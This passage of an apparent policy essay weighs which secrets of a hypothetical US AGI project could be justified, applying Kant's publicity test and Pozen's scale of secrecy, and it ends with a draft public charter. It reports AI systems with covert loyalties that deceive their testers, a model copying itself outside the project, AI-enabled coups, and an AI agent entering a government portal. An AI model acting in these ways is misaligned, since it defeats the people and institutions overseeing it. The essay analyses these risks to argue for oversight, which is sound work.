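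On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Its published duties are modest, though its name and leadership might arouse suspicion. Its leader, Jay Clayton, is also the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, and one of its vice chairs is the Pentagon's chief technology officer. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, the Force will review the risks of AI and the government's systems for reporting hacks and other incidents. Officials said it would leave industry with the main responsibility for managing risks. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* adds that it will not function as an AI research laboratory.

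The Force has 120 days to write a report, so it should be due around 1 February 2027, although the work may continue for longer. The report will also cover what responsibility the federal government should have for AI, so it could recommend a larger role. Clayton told the *Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". The Commission used much the same reasoning to argue for a national project.

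The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and tries to protect American technology from misuse by foreign states and criminals, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. In a press release of 3 December, *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026), the department announced guidance for prosecutors who assess whether companies that develop or use AI have proper systems for obeying the law. This is ordinary law enforcement, based on the assumption that private companies are building most of the AI.

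Congress has also required the Pentagon, under the defence authorization act for 2026, to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The committee will study where the technology is heading and plan for it. Such a committee could exist whether the government or a private company was building AGI.

None of these initiatives is a national AGI project, judging by what officials have said about them, and none is good evidence that one exists. In June 2025 Bostrom wrote that no national government was running a leading AGI effort, "at least as far as is publicly known". That qualification is important because the public would have no evidence of such a project if officials had made it a deep secret.

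The lack of evidence is a better reason to doubt some kinds of project than others. Harris and Harris want a data centre that uses about a gigawatt of power. It would need land, builders and a huge electricity supply, so local people would notice it even if they didn't know what it was for. A government could more easily hide a classified contract with a private laboratory that already had the staff and computers, because outsiders would see the same buildings and employees as before.

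Other governments might also have secret projects. Harris and Harris say that China has announced about a quarter of a trillion dollars in AI infrastructure investments, adjusted for differences in prices, and that people could view this as a first step towards a nationally coordinated effort to build superintelligence. The investments are weak evidence of such an effort, because companies need the same infrastructure for ordinary AI products.

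### Private laboratories also keep secrets

If the government doesn't build AGI, private companies may build it in secret. They have unreleased models, which their own staff may use long before the public hears of them. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that even at this stage, someone could steal a model or its developers could misuse it.

The US government may not know much about these models either. A 2023 executive order from Joe Biden required companies to report plans to train models above a certain size and to share the results of safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse calls it the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at the development of the most advanced AI. The government revoked it in January 2025, and Trump's June 2026 order only encouraged companies to provide early access.

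A former researcher told Harris and Harris that laboratories try to crack down on technical staff they suspect of talking to the government. This is one person's account, and companies have legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets. But if it is accurate, a rule that protects secrets from competitors may also stop officials from learning about poor security. Aschenbrenner's case shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge such disputes. He wrote an internal memo criticizing OpenAI's security, and the company later fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information.

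Companies may also delay telling a government about something that directly affects it. In August 2026 OpenAI learned that one of its AI agents, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, had entered an Australian government portal, but it didn't tell the government until 10 September. Unless Australian officials had already noticed, they had no reason to ask about it for at least ten days. OpenAI may have spent that time finding out what had happened, so the delay alone doesn't prove that it was deliberately keeping a secret.

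A private company's secrets are also subject to different rules from a government's. Americans can't use the Freedom of Information Act to request a company's internal documents, and Executive Order 13526 doesn't limit what a company may keep secret. If the government took over the work, both would apply to the project's records, although officials could still withhold most of them.

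## Which of such a project's secrets would pass the tests?

Two hypothetical American projects to build AGI have the same scientists, budget and model, and differ only in what they hide.

Congress creates the chartered project by law after a public debate. The published charter sets out the project's purpose, its annual spending limit, the kinds of information it may keep secret and whose orders the model must follow. The project keeps its model weights, training methods and security arrangements secret.

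The Secretary of Defense creates the hidden programme as an unacknowledged special access programme. The money comes from defence budget lines listed under other names. A private laboratory does the work under a classified contract, in data centres it already owns. Apart from the staff, only the president, a few senior officials and eight leaders of Congress, who have had a short briefing, know about the programme.

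A government could be right to hide some of a project's secrets and wrong to hide others, so it makes sense to consider them one at a time. For each secret, we can ask how deep it is on Pozen's scale, whether public rules cover it, and whether announcing the maxim behind it, including everything in it that affects someone's rights, would defeat its purpose. If it would, under Luban's amendment to Kant's test we also ask whether the people who resisted would have a good reason. Neither Kant nor Pozen discussed AGI, so the answers in the table extend their tests to a new case and should not be attributed to them.

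| Secret | Depth in the chartered project | Depth in the hidden programme | Do public rules cover it? | Would announcing the maxim defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Not secret | Deep | Chartered: nothing to cover. Hidden: only the general rules for unacknowledged programmes | Probably, because rivals might race or attack and citizens might object |
| Total budget | Not secret | Deep | Chartered: the statute sets it. Hidden: Congress votes for the money under other names | No, if the aim is to protect technical details; yes, if it is to avoid a debate |
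| Weights and training methods | Shallow | Deep | Chartered: the charter lists them. Hidden: only the general classification rules | No |
| Measured capabilities | Shallow | Deep | Chartered: yes, if the charter says which results officials may withhold. Hidden: only the general classification rules | No for dangerous details; yes for misleading people about how powerful the model is |
| Serious incidents | Shallow, if the charter allows only a delay | Deep | Chartered: yes, if it limits the delay. Hidden: in part, since officials may not classify incidents to avoid embarrassment | No for a short delay during repairs; yes for hiding them to escape blame |
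| Purposes | Main purposes public, particular plans shallow | Deep | Chartered: yes. Hidden: hardly | No for most defensive plans; often yes for plans to dominate others |
| Rules the model obeys | Mostly public | Deep | Chartered: yes. Hidden: hardly | No for most rules; yes for permission to break the law |
| Whose orders it follows | Not secret | Deep, perhaps even for the staff | Chartered: yes. Hidden: no | No for a lawful chain of command; yes for loyalty to one person |

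All of the hidden programme's secrets are deep, because someone who doesn't know the programme exists can't ask about its budget or accidents. Hiding the programme's existence also hides many things the government had no particular reason to conceal.

### Weights, money, capabilities and accidents

The weights are the easiest case. The maxim would be something like "we keep the weights secret so that nobody can copy the model". The government could announce this without losing anything, since thieves already know the weights are worth stealing. Training methods mostly pass for the same reason, but secrecy about methods for making a model safe is harder to justify. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that a powerful AI out of control could endanger humanity wherever it was built. If the project found a way to prevent this and withheld it from foreign laboratories to preserve its lead, people everywhere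 would have some reason to object.

Pozen points out that the US Constitution requires the government to publish an account of all public money, but only "from time to time". In 1980 a federal appeals court concluded that the framers had meant to let Congress and the president keep some military spending secret. The hidden programme's funding may therefore well be lawful, but it is still hard to defend, because most members of Congress vote for the money without knowing what it will buy. From a published total, a rival could learn roughly how large the project was, but not how its model worked.

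Some information about a model's measured capabilities is easier to justify hiding than the rest. The government has a good reason to hide instructions for making a virus, or a list of the flaws its model has found in a rival's computer networks. It has less reason to hide that the model can find such flaws faster than any human team. Even that fact could help a rival by confirming that the approach works, which might justify delaying its release. But the government couldn't announce a policy of letting people believe that AI was much weaker than it was. Voters, workers and companies would stop believing its statements about AI, and they would be right to resent being misled about their own prospects.

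Accidents resemble the imaginary virus that the CDC kept quiet about. Suppose the model copies itself onto computers outside the project, which Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a sufficiently powerful model could do before its training was complete. The charter could say openly that officials may wait a few days before announcing such an escape, so that engineers can look for the copies. People might accept that, but they would have a strong objection to months of silence, especially if the copies had reached the computers of a bank or hospital that could have protected itself if warned.

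### Purposes, rules and loyalties

Pozen notes that secret programmes tend to expand beyond their original scope. If the chartered project began as research into defending computer networks and turned to influencing foreign elections, somebody could compare the new work with the published purpose. Nobody outside the hidden programme could make that comparison, because only the people who might change its purpose know what it was.

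Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a research report on how a few people could use AI to seize power, gives a useful example about the rules a model obeys. During a crisis with a rival power, military officials buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state wants the robots to obey him because he is commander-in-chief. Engineers train them to follow both him and the law but don't make clear which comes first, so the robots carry out his illegal orders in some circumstances.

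This example doesn't require anyone to have planned a coup. But an official who applied Kant's test would have to write the maxim down, and she would notice that nobody had decided what the robots should do when the president's orders conflicted with the law. If she wrote that they obey the president even when he breaks the law, she could hardly announce it, because legislators would refuse to pay for the robots and officers would refuse to deploy them, both with good reason.

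Forethought recommends that AI developers share their model specs, documents describing how a model should behave. One objection is that adversaries would study the rules for weaknesses. An enemy who knew that a drone would never fire near a hospital could park trucks next to a hospital. That may justify hiding some detailed rules of combat, but not who has authority over the drone, because a model will work just as well if the government tells everyone that it takes orders only from certain offices, acting within the law.

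Secret loyalty is the clearest failure in the table. Forethought uses the term for an AI system that appears to serve the public or the law but covertly works for one person or a small group. The loyalty depends on deceiving the people who test the system, who would remove it if they knew. It could also be a deeper secret than any Pozen describes, since perhaps only one person would know of it.

### The case for hiding the project's existence

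Officials could defend hiding the project by arguing that announcing it would start a race. A rival that learned of the project would probably speed up its own work, and both sides might then neglect safety. Chessen and Martell fear that modelling an AGI project on the Manhattan Project could set off a militarized race.

A rival might instead try to stop the project by sabotaging or attacking it, as Aschenbrenner fears in *Situational Awareness*. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to plan for military threats as the project nears completion. If a rival thought that AGI would give the United States a lasting military advantage, it would have reason to act before the model was ready. A rival that knew nothing about the project would not have that reason.

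Secrecy might even make the project safer. Aschenbrenner imagines leaders with ambiguous safety test results who are considering a three-month delay when they hear that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. If no rival knew about the project, they could more easily wait the three months. Foreigners would benefit from that caution too, although nobody could ask them about it.

These are serious reasons, but they assume that secrecy works against rivals. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that training the largest models takes huge, visible and expensive infrastructure. Many steps in the supply chain depend on only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has at least six manufacturers. Belfield reports that a training run in 2030 could need the equivalent of tens of millions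 of Nvidia H100 chips and five gigawatts of power, which he compares to the demand of a city of one million.

Belfield discusses how governments could detect unauthorized training by companies, but a foreign intelligence service could watch the same chip orders and power lines. He admits his argument would weaken if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power, or if developers could spread training across many sites.

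The hidden programme is harder to detect than a new complex in the desert because the laboratory already has its data centres. A rival would see a large American company training large models, as it had before, and would miss only the government's involvement. That involvement might matter little to the rival, which already had reason to race against the company, but it would matter a great deal to American citizens because it would change whom they should question and what the model might be for.

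Secrecy may also come too late to prevent a race. Aschenbrenner expects China to have launched a formidable AGI effort by the time Washington starts its own, and expects someone to discover that Chinese spies have infiltrated the American laboratories. If he is right about the spies, the Chinese government would be among the first outsiders to learn of the hidden programme, long before allies and American voters.

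A government also can't reassure anyone about a programme it won't admit to having. Chessen and Martell recommend careful diplomacy with China, in which the United States presents its work as a peaceful scientific endeavour. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to develop ways of verifying an international agreement to limit AI, possibly including controls inside the chips. Neither is possible while the programme stays hidden. A rival that discovered it would also have little reason to believe anything the United States then said about its purpose.

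Timing weakens the case further. Pozen distinguishes deep secrets about what a government has done from those about what it is still considering. Privately discussing for a few weeks whether to start an AGI project seems much easier to excuse than secretly running one for years, although Pozen expects hidden deliberation to produce worse decisions. But at that stage there is nothing to sabotage, and public debate would do the most good. Later there is more to protect, but the project is also larger and harder to hide.

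If the government announced only that it might or might not have an AGI project, rivals would probably assume that it did and race anyway. Citizens would have a little more notice, but they still couldn't tell whether there was a budget to question or a director to summon.

Under Kant's test, the hidden programme's maxim would be something like "we will build a system more powerful than any army and tell nobody until it is finished". Rivals would resist, but it is debatable whether they would be justified, since Kant's growing neighbour would also resist an attack by states that had good reason to fear it. Citizens have a better objection, because they are paying for the system and may have to live under whoever controls it. Pozen notes the paradox that the best justification for a deep secret is that its keepers cannot justify it to anyone else. The danger of a race or an attack seems a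 good reason to hide locations, schedules and technical progress, but a poor reason to hide the whole project for years.

### What did citizens approve?

Suppose the chartered project's statute authorizes "research into artificial intelligence" and lets officials classify the results. Most voters might picture better chatbots and faster medical research, but Bostrom expects AGI to allow widespread automation of intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work. A voter who had approved the research might never have imagined that it could replace all human police officers.

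This is Pozen's problem of notice. He raises a version of it about the atomic bomb, suggesting that Americans might have felt differently about declaring war if they had known it could lead to the use of such a weapon. Nuclear physicists could at least have told them roughly what to expect, whereas AI experts may not know themselves. Belfield writes that developers often learn what a system can do only after training or even releasing it. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that new abilities can surprise the people who built the model, and that progress may come in sudden jumps.

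Officials are hiding nothing when they don't yet know what the model will be able to do, so citizens have no complaint about secrecy on the day the statute passes. They do have a complaint once the project measures an alarming new ability that legislators never thought of and classifies the result under that statute.

Legislators could reduce the problem by describing abilities in terms of their effects on people. They don't need to understand how a model works to forbid the project from building one that can run a police force, or to require it to return to Congress before building one. This would give citizens more notice than a long technical definition of AGI would.

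They could also tie the review to computing power. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubled, while Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one. Effective computing power also counts improvements in efficiency. Belfield notes that GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, and that another jump of that size is possible by 2030. If effective computing power grew 10,000-fold, a rule based on doubling would trigger 13 reviews and a rule based on sixfold increases only five, and a dangerous ability could appear between any two reviews.

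Public discussion of AGI also gives citizens some notice. *Situational Awareness* predicts that superintelligence will be a military weapon, but few voters will have read it. Chessen and Martell think it a mistake to regard AGI as a "wonder weapon" because they expect it to be useful in countless fields. A citizen who hears both predictions knows that AGI may have large effects, but not which secret to ask about.

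### When AI systems replace the staff

Pozen's scale partly measures how many people know of a secret and how varied they are. A government normally can't run a large programme without telling many people something about it. Some of them will be lawyers, accountants or engineers with their own standards, and any of them may object, resign or call a newspaper. In March 2004, the threat of resignations led George W. Bush to change his surveillance programme before the public knew about it.

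Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this restraint. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did those jobs, a leader could make the whole workforce loyal to himself. He could also develop new weapons without employing anyone who might expose the work. Forethought stresses that this would require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when it published its report.

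Suppose the chartered project starts with 3,000 staff and, after two years, needs only 40, because copies of its model do the rest of the research. Fewer people now know what the project is doing, and those who remain are probably senior managers with similar interests. The project's secrets have therefore become deeper, even though officials haven't classified anything new or changed the charter. The same would happen to the hidden programme, which started from a worse position.

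The AI copies shouldn't be counted as people who know the secret. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if each were as efficient as a human brain. The copies might all have access to the secret, but they would come from one model with one set of instructions. Pozen cares about variety because different people notice different problems and can act on them, so a billion identical copies that never question an order provide less of a check than one lawyer who is willing to object.

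This also weakens one argument for a government project. Aschenbrenner trusts the government more than private companies partly because courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained its power for centuries. But a general's refusal restrains the government only if it still needs generals, and the AI systems that Aschenbrenner expects could make many such people unnecessary. Private companies may also gain power without democratic checks. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that using advanced AI internally may give them abilities once associated with states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons. If the hidden programme's contractor kept the best systems to itself, even the officials supervising it might not know about them.

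But AI systems could be better than people at refusing, because engineers could train them to follow the law and they would have no livelihoods to protect. Forethought recommends rules of this kind, including one that systems doing AI research must refuse to insert secret loyalties into other systems.

But obeying the law may not be enough. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some of the engineers wanted ethical limits too, but managers successfully argued that these would reduce productivity. The system then complies with legal but unethical requests that could later make a coup possible. A human engineer might have found such a request suspicious and asked a colleague about it.

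Hiding the model's rules becomes much more serious if those rules have to replace the judgment of staff. A citizen in 1944 didn't need to read the army's instructions to its clerks, because the clerks could recognize a crime for themselves. If AI systems do the clerks' jobs, their instructions may determine whether anyone objects.

### Review that comes too late

The argument for approving secrets by approving the rules that govern them depends on citizens later learning what officials did and being able to respond. With most secrets, citizens can still respond when they find out. Congress was able to take control of nuclear policy in 1946, a year after Hiroshima, because the officials who had hidden the bomb still obeyed Congress.

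Officials who controlled AGI might not need to obey anyone. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, as long as the other forces didn't intervene. After a coup, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little, because AI systems could replace the strikers. The new rulers might stay in power indefinitely. Citizens would then be unable to do anything about the secret programme, even after learning everything about it.

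A review can also come too late because the technology moves faster than the reviewers. Forethought suggests that an advanced AI system could do a month's thinking in a day, or even a year's. Special access programmes have an annual review. At the slower rate, a single copy would do about thirty years of thinking between reviews, and about 120 years between presidential elections. Acting on that thinking would take longer, because experiments take time and somebody has to build the factories and robots. Even so, an annual reviewer could find a project quite unlike the one she had last examined.

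Bostrom similarly compares fast AI development to a military campaign, which can't be run by issuing regulations and needs commanders who can respond to events. The result would then depend heavily on the values and competence of the people in charge. Aschenbrenner also expects the situation to change every week. If either is right, a government has reason to let a few people decide quickly, but it is also more dangerous to find out a year later that those people were badly chosen.

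Less dramatic changes could also be hard to undo. Suppose the hidden programme produces an air defence system, and the armed forces come to rely on it before the public learns of it. There has been no coup, and Congress is free to cancel the system, but doing so would leave the country undefended against air attack until it had a replacement. Citizens could still punish the officials responsible, but they would have little choice left about the policy.

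Forethought therefore argues that protections must be in place by the time AI systems can meaningfully help with a coup. Pozen's emphasis on early disclosure supports the same conclusion. In the chartered project, if some of the review takes place before each major step, such as training a larger model or giving it control of weapons, citizens can still influence what happens. In the hidden programme, only the eight members of Congress could object in time, and they know only what they heard at a briefing.

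### A government too strong to need secrecy

Kant admitted that someone with far superior power doesn't need to hide his plans. AGI might give a government that kind of power, so his publicity test could fail when people needed it most.

Suppose the president plans to use AGI to stay in office for life. If he announces this before the model is ready, Congress can cut off the money, staff can leave and voters can remove him. The plan fails the publicity test because announcing it would defeat it. If he waits until he controls an army of obedient robots, he can announce the plan and nobody will be able to stop him, even though it is no more just than before.

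One remedy is to apply the test at an earlier date, much as Kant asked whether a people could have announced, when founding their state, that they might later rebel. An official can ask whether the government could have announced the plan when Congress was first deciding whether to pay for the project and other people still had the power to refuse.

Luban's amendment also helps, because its test is whether people would have good grounds for resisting, which they could have even if they were certain to lose. Forethought appeals to a related idea, the veil of ignorance, which Rawls made famous. People behind the veil choose rules without knowing what position they will hold. Forethought thinks even the most powerful leaders would have good reason, behind the veil, to support strong protections against AI-enabled coups, presumably because any of them might end up among the losers.

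Either remedy makes the test depend more on judgement and less on predicting what people would do. That drawback seems worth accepting, since predicted resistance is weak evidence about justice when one side is certain to win.

The caveat also affects how much credit the chartered project deserves for being open. A weak state that announces an AGI project risks being stopped by its neighbours, while a state with a commanding lead risks very little. The leading state's openness still lets its citizens debate the charter, but it is poor evidence that the project treats other countries fairly. A government that hid its project for years and then published everything on the day it became unbeatable would deserve hardly any credit.

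### The claims of foreigners

Second-order publicity requires the approval of a government's own citizens. Kant's test is wider, since it covers any action that affects other people's rights. The chartered project could win a fair vote in Congress and still fail Kant's test because of what it would do to people abroad.

Pozen thinks a government has a lesser duty to inform foreigners than citizens, even when a secret affects the foreigners more directly. He bases this on customary law and democratic theory. His view is plausible for ordinary secrets, because foreigners neither elect the government nor pay for it, and some of them are its enemies. But an AGI project could affect foreigners much more than ordinary secrets do. Forethought warns that rapid progress might give one country extreme dominance over the others. Anyone who seized power in that country could then effectively control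 the rest of the world. A farmer in Kenya would have a large stake in whether the American president obeyed the American Constitution, but couldn't vote in American elections.

Bostrom observes that an American national project would exclude countries that produce 74 per cent of the world's economic output, or 85 per cent after adjusting for price differences. He is talking about ownership and influence, not information, but people with no influence over a project have more reason to want to know about it.

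A lesser duty is still a duty, and its size probably depends on how the secret affects people. The farmer loses nothing if the Americans hide the weights or the address of a data centre. But he has a strong claim to hear about an escaped model that could damage his country's hospitals, or a plan to decide which technologies his country may have. Neither claim depends on his nationality, and the government could meet both without telling him how to build anything.

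Aschenbrenner wants the United States to develop a non-proliferation regime for superintelligence and, if necessary, enforce it on other countries. Whether that passes Kant's test depends on how the government does it. Belfield proposes an agreement under which countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. The United States could announce that policy, and would have to, because other governments need to know the condition in order to meet it. A secret campaign to sabotage every foreign laboratory is harder to defend, because it would fail if its targets knew of it, and at least the harmless laboratories would have good reason to resist.

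A strict reader of Kant might answer that the test doesn't yet apply between rivals. Kant thought there could be international law only where states had joined a lawful association to keep the peace, and the United States and China may not have done so. But his formula refers to the rights of other people, and he thought a similar test would apply to the rights people have as citizens of the world. It would also be strange if a government could avoid the test by refusing to join such an association.

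Including other countries in the project would answer part of the complaint. Belfield favours a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, which he thinks could be more legitimate and less adversarial than a purely national project. More governments with different interests would know about the work, so its secrets would be shallower. People in rival and poorer countries would still be left out, although Belfield hopes for later agreements with adversaries.

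Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the project should plan from the beginning how the United States would use a decisive advantage. The plan should be non-violent, let adversaries keep their sovereignty and give them no reason to retaliate. She admits that this may be impossible. But if the government adopted such a plan, it would have a strong reason to publish it, because the plan could reassure adversaries only if they knew about it.

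## What would the public have to be told, and who would check?

Suppose a journalist suspects the government is building AGI in secret. She can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but she has to describe them well enough for officials to find them. She can't do that because she doesn't know which agency runs the programme or what officials call it. Pozen calls this a problem of "prerequisite knowledge". Congress could allow vaguer requests, but he expects the results would quickly overwhelm both the agencies and the people asking.

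A well-founded suspicion may not help much either. Manes writes in *Secret Law* that an agency is supposed to answer a request within twenty days, which he thinks is perhaps the most frequently violated rule in federal law. An agency can also ignore the request and hope that nobody sues. The first lawsuit seeking the legal basis for targeted killings began in June 2010. The government didn't release a single legal opinion until four years and another lawsuit later, and two more years of litigation produced only a handful of further documents.

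Lawsuits have the same weakness as requests, because someone has to know enough to file one. Pozen still thinks judges can be of some use. A disclosure they order may contain a hint of a deeper secret, and they could give officials a reason to consult more widely by deferring more readily to secrecy claims that several agencies had examined. But he also warns that requests and lawsuits may encourage deeper secrecy, since an official can avoid both by hiding a programme's existence.

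### Disclosure that nobody has to request

Pozen prefers disclosure duties that apply whether or not anyone requests the information. Congress can require officials to report what types of activity they have begun, why, by what procedures and under what legal authority, while letting them withhold the details. For example, the Defense Department might have to report that it had started training AI systems for weapons research under a particular statute. Outsiders would not learn how the systems worked, but many more people would know that a secret existed, roughly what it concerned and which committee to question. The secret would be shallower on two of Pozen's indices, and on a third if the report came before the work started.

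Congress can't list in advance everything that voters may one day need to know, and very detailed disclosure duties would create too much paperwork for both branches. Pozen therefore recommends describing activities in general terms and giving Congress more information than the public. A 2008 law took this approach to surveillance, giving four congressional committees the surveillance court's significant legal interpretations but guaranteeing the public only statistics. Members could then examine the court's reasoning, although the phone records programme stayed hidden from most voters for another five years.

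Pozen also wants officials to disclose how they interpret the law, since what a president thinks the law allows is a good guide to what he will do. Neal Katyal, a law professor, proposed that the president notify Congress whenever he decides that a treaty doesn't apply to a conflict. Under that rule, George W. Bush would have had to reveal his administration's view that the Geneva Conventions did not prevent it from holding prisoners in secret CIA prisons. The nearest thing to advance notice that Pozen finds is a television interview in which Vice President Cheney said the government would have to work on "the dark side".

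Kitrosser's proposal is more relevant to AGI. She would make the president publish a notice whenever he modifies, suspends or waives a published executive order. As Goitein points out, a president can change such an order just by departing from it, without telling anyone. Executive Order 13526, for example, forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, but citizens who rely on it can't be sure it still binds the president.

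In Sweden's more ambitious system, government departments keep an official register of their documents, except for internal working drafts. Officials can still refuse to release a document, but it is harder for them to make it disappear, and outsiders can see roughly what a department is doing. An American version might list only types of documents, or be open only to other officials. Pozen thinks even a limited register like this could make secrets much less deep. For an AGI project, listing only types of documents seems safer, because the titles of individual test reports could reveal which abilities the project had found.

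### People who can object in time

Reports usually arrive after officials have acted, and they don't give legislators a chance to argue. Pozen therefore also wants officials to explain and defend some plans to outsiders beforehand. He thinks Congress is the best audience because its members answer to voters and can make laws, whereas federal judges can't give advisory opinions. Officials don't need to consult many people, because on his scale the variety of people can matter more than their number.

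The briefings for the Gang of Eight are a poor form of consultation. Pozen thinks the simplest and most important improvement would be to let staff with security clearances attend. That would have addressed Senator Rockefeller's complaint that he couldn't consult his own staff. Congress could also rotate the group's membership, let its members share more with colleagues, or require officials to brief additional legislators on request. Harold Koh, another law professor, suggested that a core group of legislators meet the president regularly to discuss plans while officials were still making them.

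Presidents tend to reply that Congress leaks. Pozen finds this plausible but says he knows of no one who offered evidence for it during the Bush years. The Manhattan Project provides a little evidence for both sides, since one congressman apparently talked to a reporter, but the reporter kept quiet.

When officials won't tell Congress, other parts of the executive branch can do some of the checking. Katyal's proposals include

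- laws that require agencies to consult each other;
- ombudsmen appointed by the minority party in Congress when one party controls the government;
- better protection for civil servants;
- wider use of the State Department's Dissent Channel, through which diplomats can challenge policy without fear of reprisal.

Pozen adds that a president could declassify documents sooner if only one agency had reviewed them. Officials who had let others examine their reasons would then be able to keep their documents secret for longer. The Bush administration allowed little such review. The Justice Department would not show even the National Security Agency the legal justification for the surveillance the agency was carrying out.

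Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule object that a president who wants power won't create checks on himself, and that a weak Congress won't force him to. Pozen answers that many of these checks would restrain the president's subordinates, and that even a badly motivated president might not want one faction to control everything he hears. *Secret Reason-Giving* also defends internal scrutiny, arguing that having to give reasons in a classified setting modestly constrains officials. But internal reviewers can't replace Congress, because the public did not elect them and may not know they exist.

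### Notices and expiry dates for secret law

Rudesill, a law professor at Ohio State University who has worked in all three branches of government, applies the same idea to law in *How Americans Can Regulate Secret Lawmaking by the U.S. Government*. Rudesill defines secret law as any binding legal authority that officials have classified or otherwise not published. Both Congress and the executive branch make such law. Over 36 years, Congress passed 68 statutes with 124 provisions that seem to give legal force to 94 classified addenda. Congress keeps the addenda in a safe, and none has become public.

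Rudesill sets out his rules more fully in Just Security's *It's Time to Come to Terms With Secret Law*. Secret law must stay within public law as the public understands it. It may limit the government's power but not increase it, and it may not create crimes or impose other duties on the public. Each branch should review it in several stages, and Congress should see all of it. He also proposes a permanent corps of nonpartisan lawyers cleared to read every secret law, so that the people drafting a new one know what is in the existing ones.

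His central rule is that a secret law should never be more than a shallow secret. Whenever the executive makes one, it should publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Rudesill's model notice gives

- the office that issued the law and the agencies it concerns;
- an index number;
- the general subject, such as "Surveillance";
- the dates on which the law takes effect, expires and becomes public.

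In the model, a secret law expires four years after it takes effect, the length of a presidential term. If officials want to keep it, they must review it, approve it again and publish another notice, so they can't avoid responsibility by saying they inherited it. Outsiders can also use the index numbers to count how many secret laws an office has made and notice any sudden rise.

Goitein has proposed public notice for every kind of secret law, and *Secret Law* endorses this principle. Manes also wants a stricter test for keeping law secret than for classifying facts, which officials may do when they reasonably expect disclosure to cause damage. He suggests a test courts use before closing their own proceedings, which requires a "substantial probability" of harm to an overriding interest. He would put the limits in a public statute and let judges enforce them.

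These proposals might not expose a hidden AGI programme, because a programme isn't a law. If its lawyers decided they needed no new legal opinion, they would have nothing to announce. If they wrote one, the public might see a notice with the subject "Artificial intelligence", which could equally refer to software for sorting satellite photographs. To rule out deep secrecy about AGI, a government would have to require notice of the project itself.

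### What American law already requires

Federal law requires some disclosure about secret programmes, but to Congress rather than the public. Under the U.S. Code, the Defense Department may not begin a special access programme until it has notified the defence committees and waited 30 days. The Code also describes two annual reports, one covering each programme's cost, milestones and expected spending, and another explaining why the department has created any new programmes.

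The Secretary of Defense can leave information out of those reports if including it would harm national security. He must then give the omitted information and his justification to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee and subcommittee, a group of at most twelve people. This waiver doesn't cover the 30-day notice. Only eight leaders of Congress heard about the hidden programme in the last section, so it may be unlawful unless telling a committee's leaders counts as notifying the committee.

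The annual reports to Congress may no longer be required. The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* still included the requirement in August 2026, but according to a note in the Code, the duty to send the reports ended on 31 December 2021. Unless Congress has restored that duty elsewhere, someone who read only the main text would think the law guarantees Congress more information than it does.

The rules also vary between departments. The U.S. Code lets the administrator of the agency that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories waive even the 30-day wait and tell only the committees' leaders. An AGI project in one of those laboratories could therefore start with less notice than the same project at the Pentagon.

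The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* sets rules for covert action that are stricter in some ways. The president must find in writing that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. He must normally report the finding to the intelligence committees before the action starts. If he tells only the Gang of Eight, he must give them written reasons, and within 180 days he must either let every committee member see the finding or explain why access must stay limited. Meanwhile, he must tell the other members that the finding exists and describe it in general terms.

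Congress added the 180-day limit and the general description in October 2010, a few months after Pozen's article appeared. Both provisions do roughly what he wanted, since a member who hasn't seen the finding at least knows it exists. Congress also required covert action notices to be in writing. Observers cited by the Congressional Research Service (2019) described limited notifications in an earlier period as oral and often cursory.

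But these better rules would mostly not apply to an AGI project. The law defines covert action as an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. Secretly sabotaging a foreign laboratory would probably qualify, but training a model in Virginia would not. Congress could fix this by extending the 180-day limit and the general description to special access programmes. Even then, the public would learn nothing, and the committees could not veto the project, because under the U.S. Code the president doesn't need their approval to begin a significant intelligence activity.

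Laws specific to AI do little to fill the gap. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a secret government project could fall outside it. In the United States, Joe Biden's national security memorandum on AI, issued in October 2024, had a classified annex. The public text mentioned the annex, so the annex was a shallow secret. Congress also writes classified addenda to its defence and intelligence bills, and rules for military AI are likely to appear in those bills. A citizen who reads a provision on AGI in such a law can't tell whether an addendum changes what the provision means in practice.

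### A draft charter

A public charter could turn these proposals into rules for an AGI project. The draft below combines them, although they were made separately and often for other purposes. Its time limits are only illustrations.

1. *Purpose.* The project will build AGI for national defence and scientific research. It may not try to influence American politics or public opinion. (The covert action statute already contains a similar ban.)
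2. *Legal authority.* The charter is a statute, and no secret opinion may contradict its public meaning. The project will publish a notice of every secret legal opinion it relies on. (Rudesill proposed both rules.)
3. *Chain of command.* The charter names the offices that may give the project orders, and the Senate confirms the people who hold them. (Aschenbrenner suggested Senate confirmation.)
4. *Rules for the model.* The project will publish the rules its models follow and whose orders they obey. Secret rules may restrict a model further but may not give it more freedom. (Forethought wants developers to share their models' rules, and the limit on secret rules adapts Rudesill's.)
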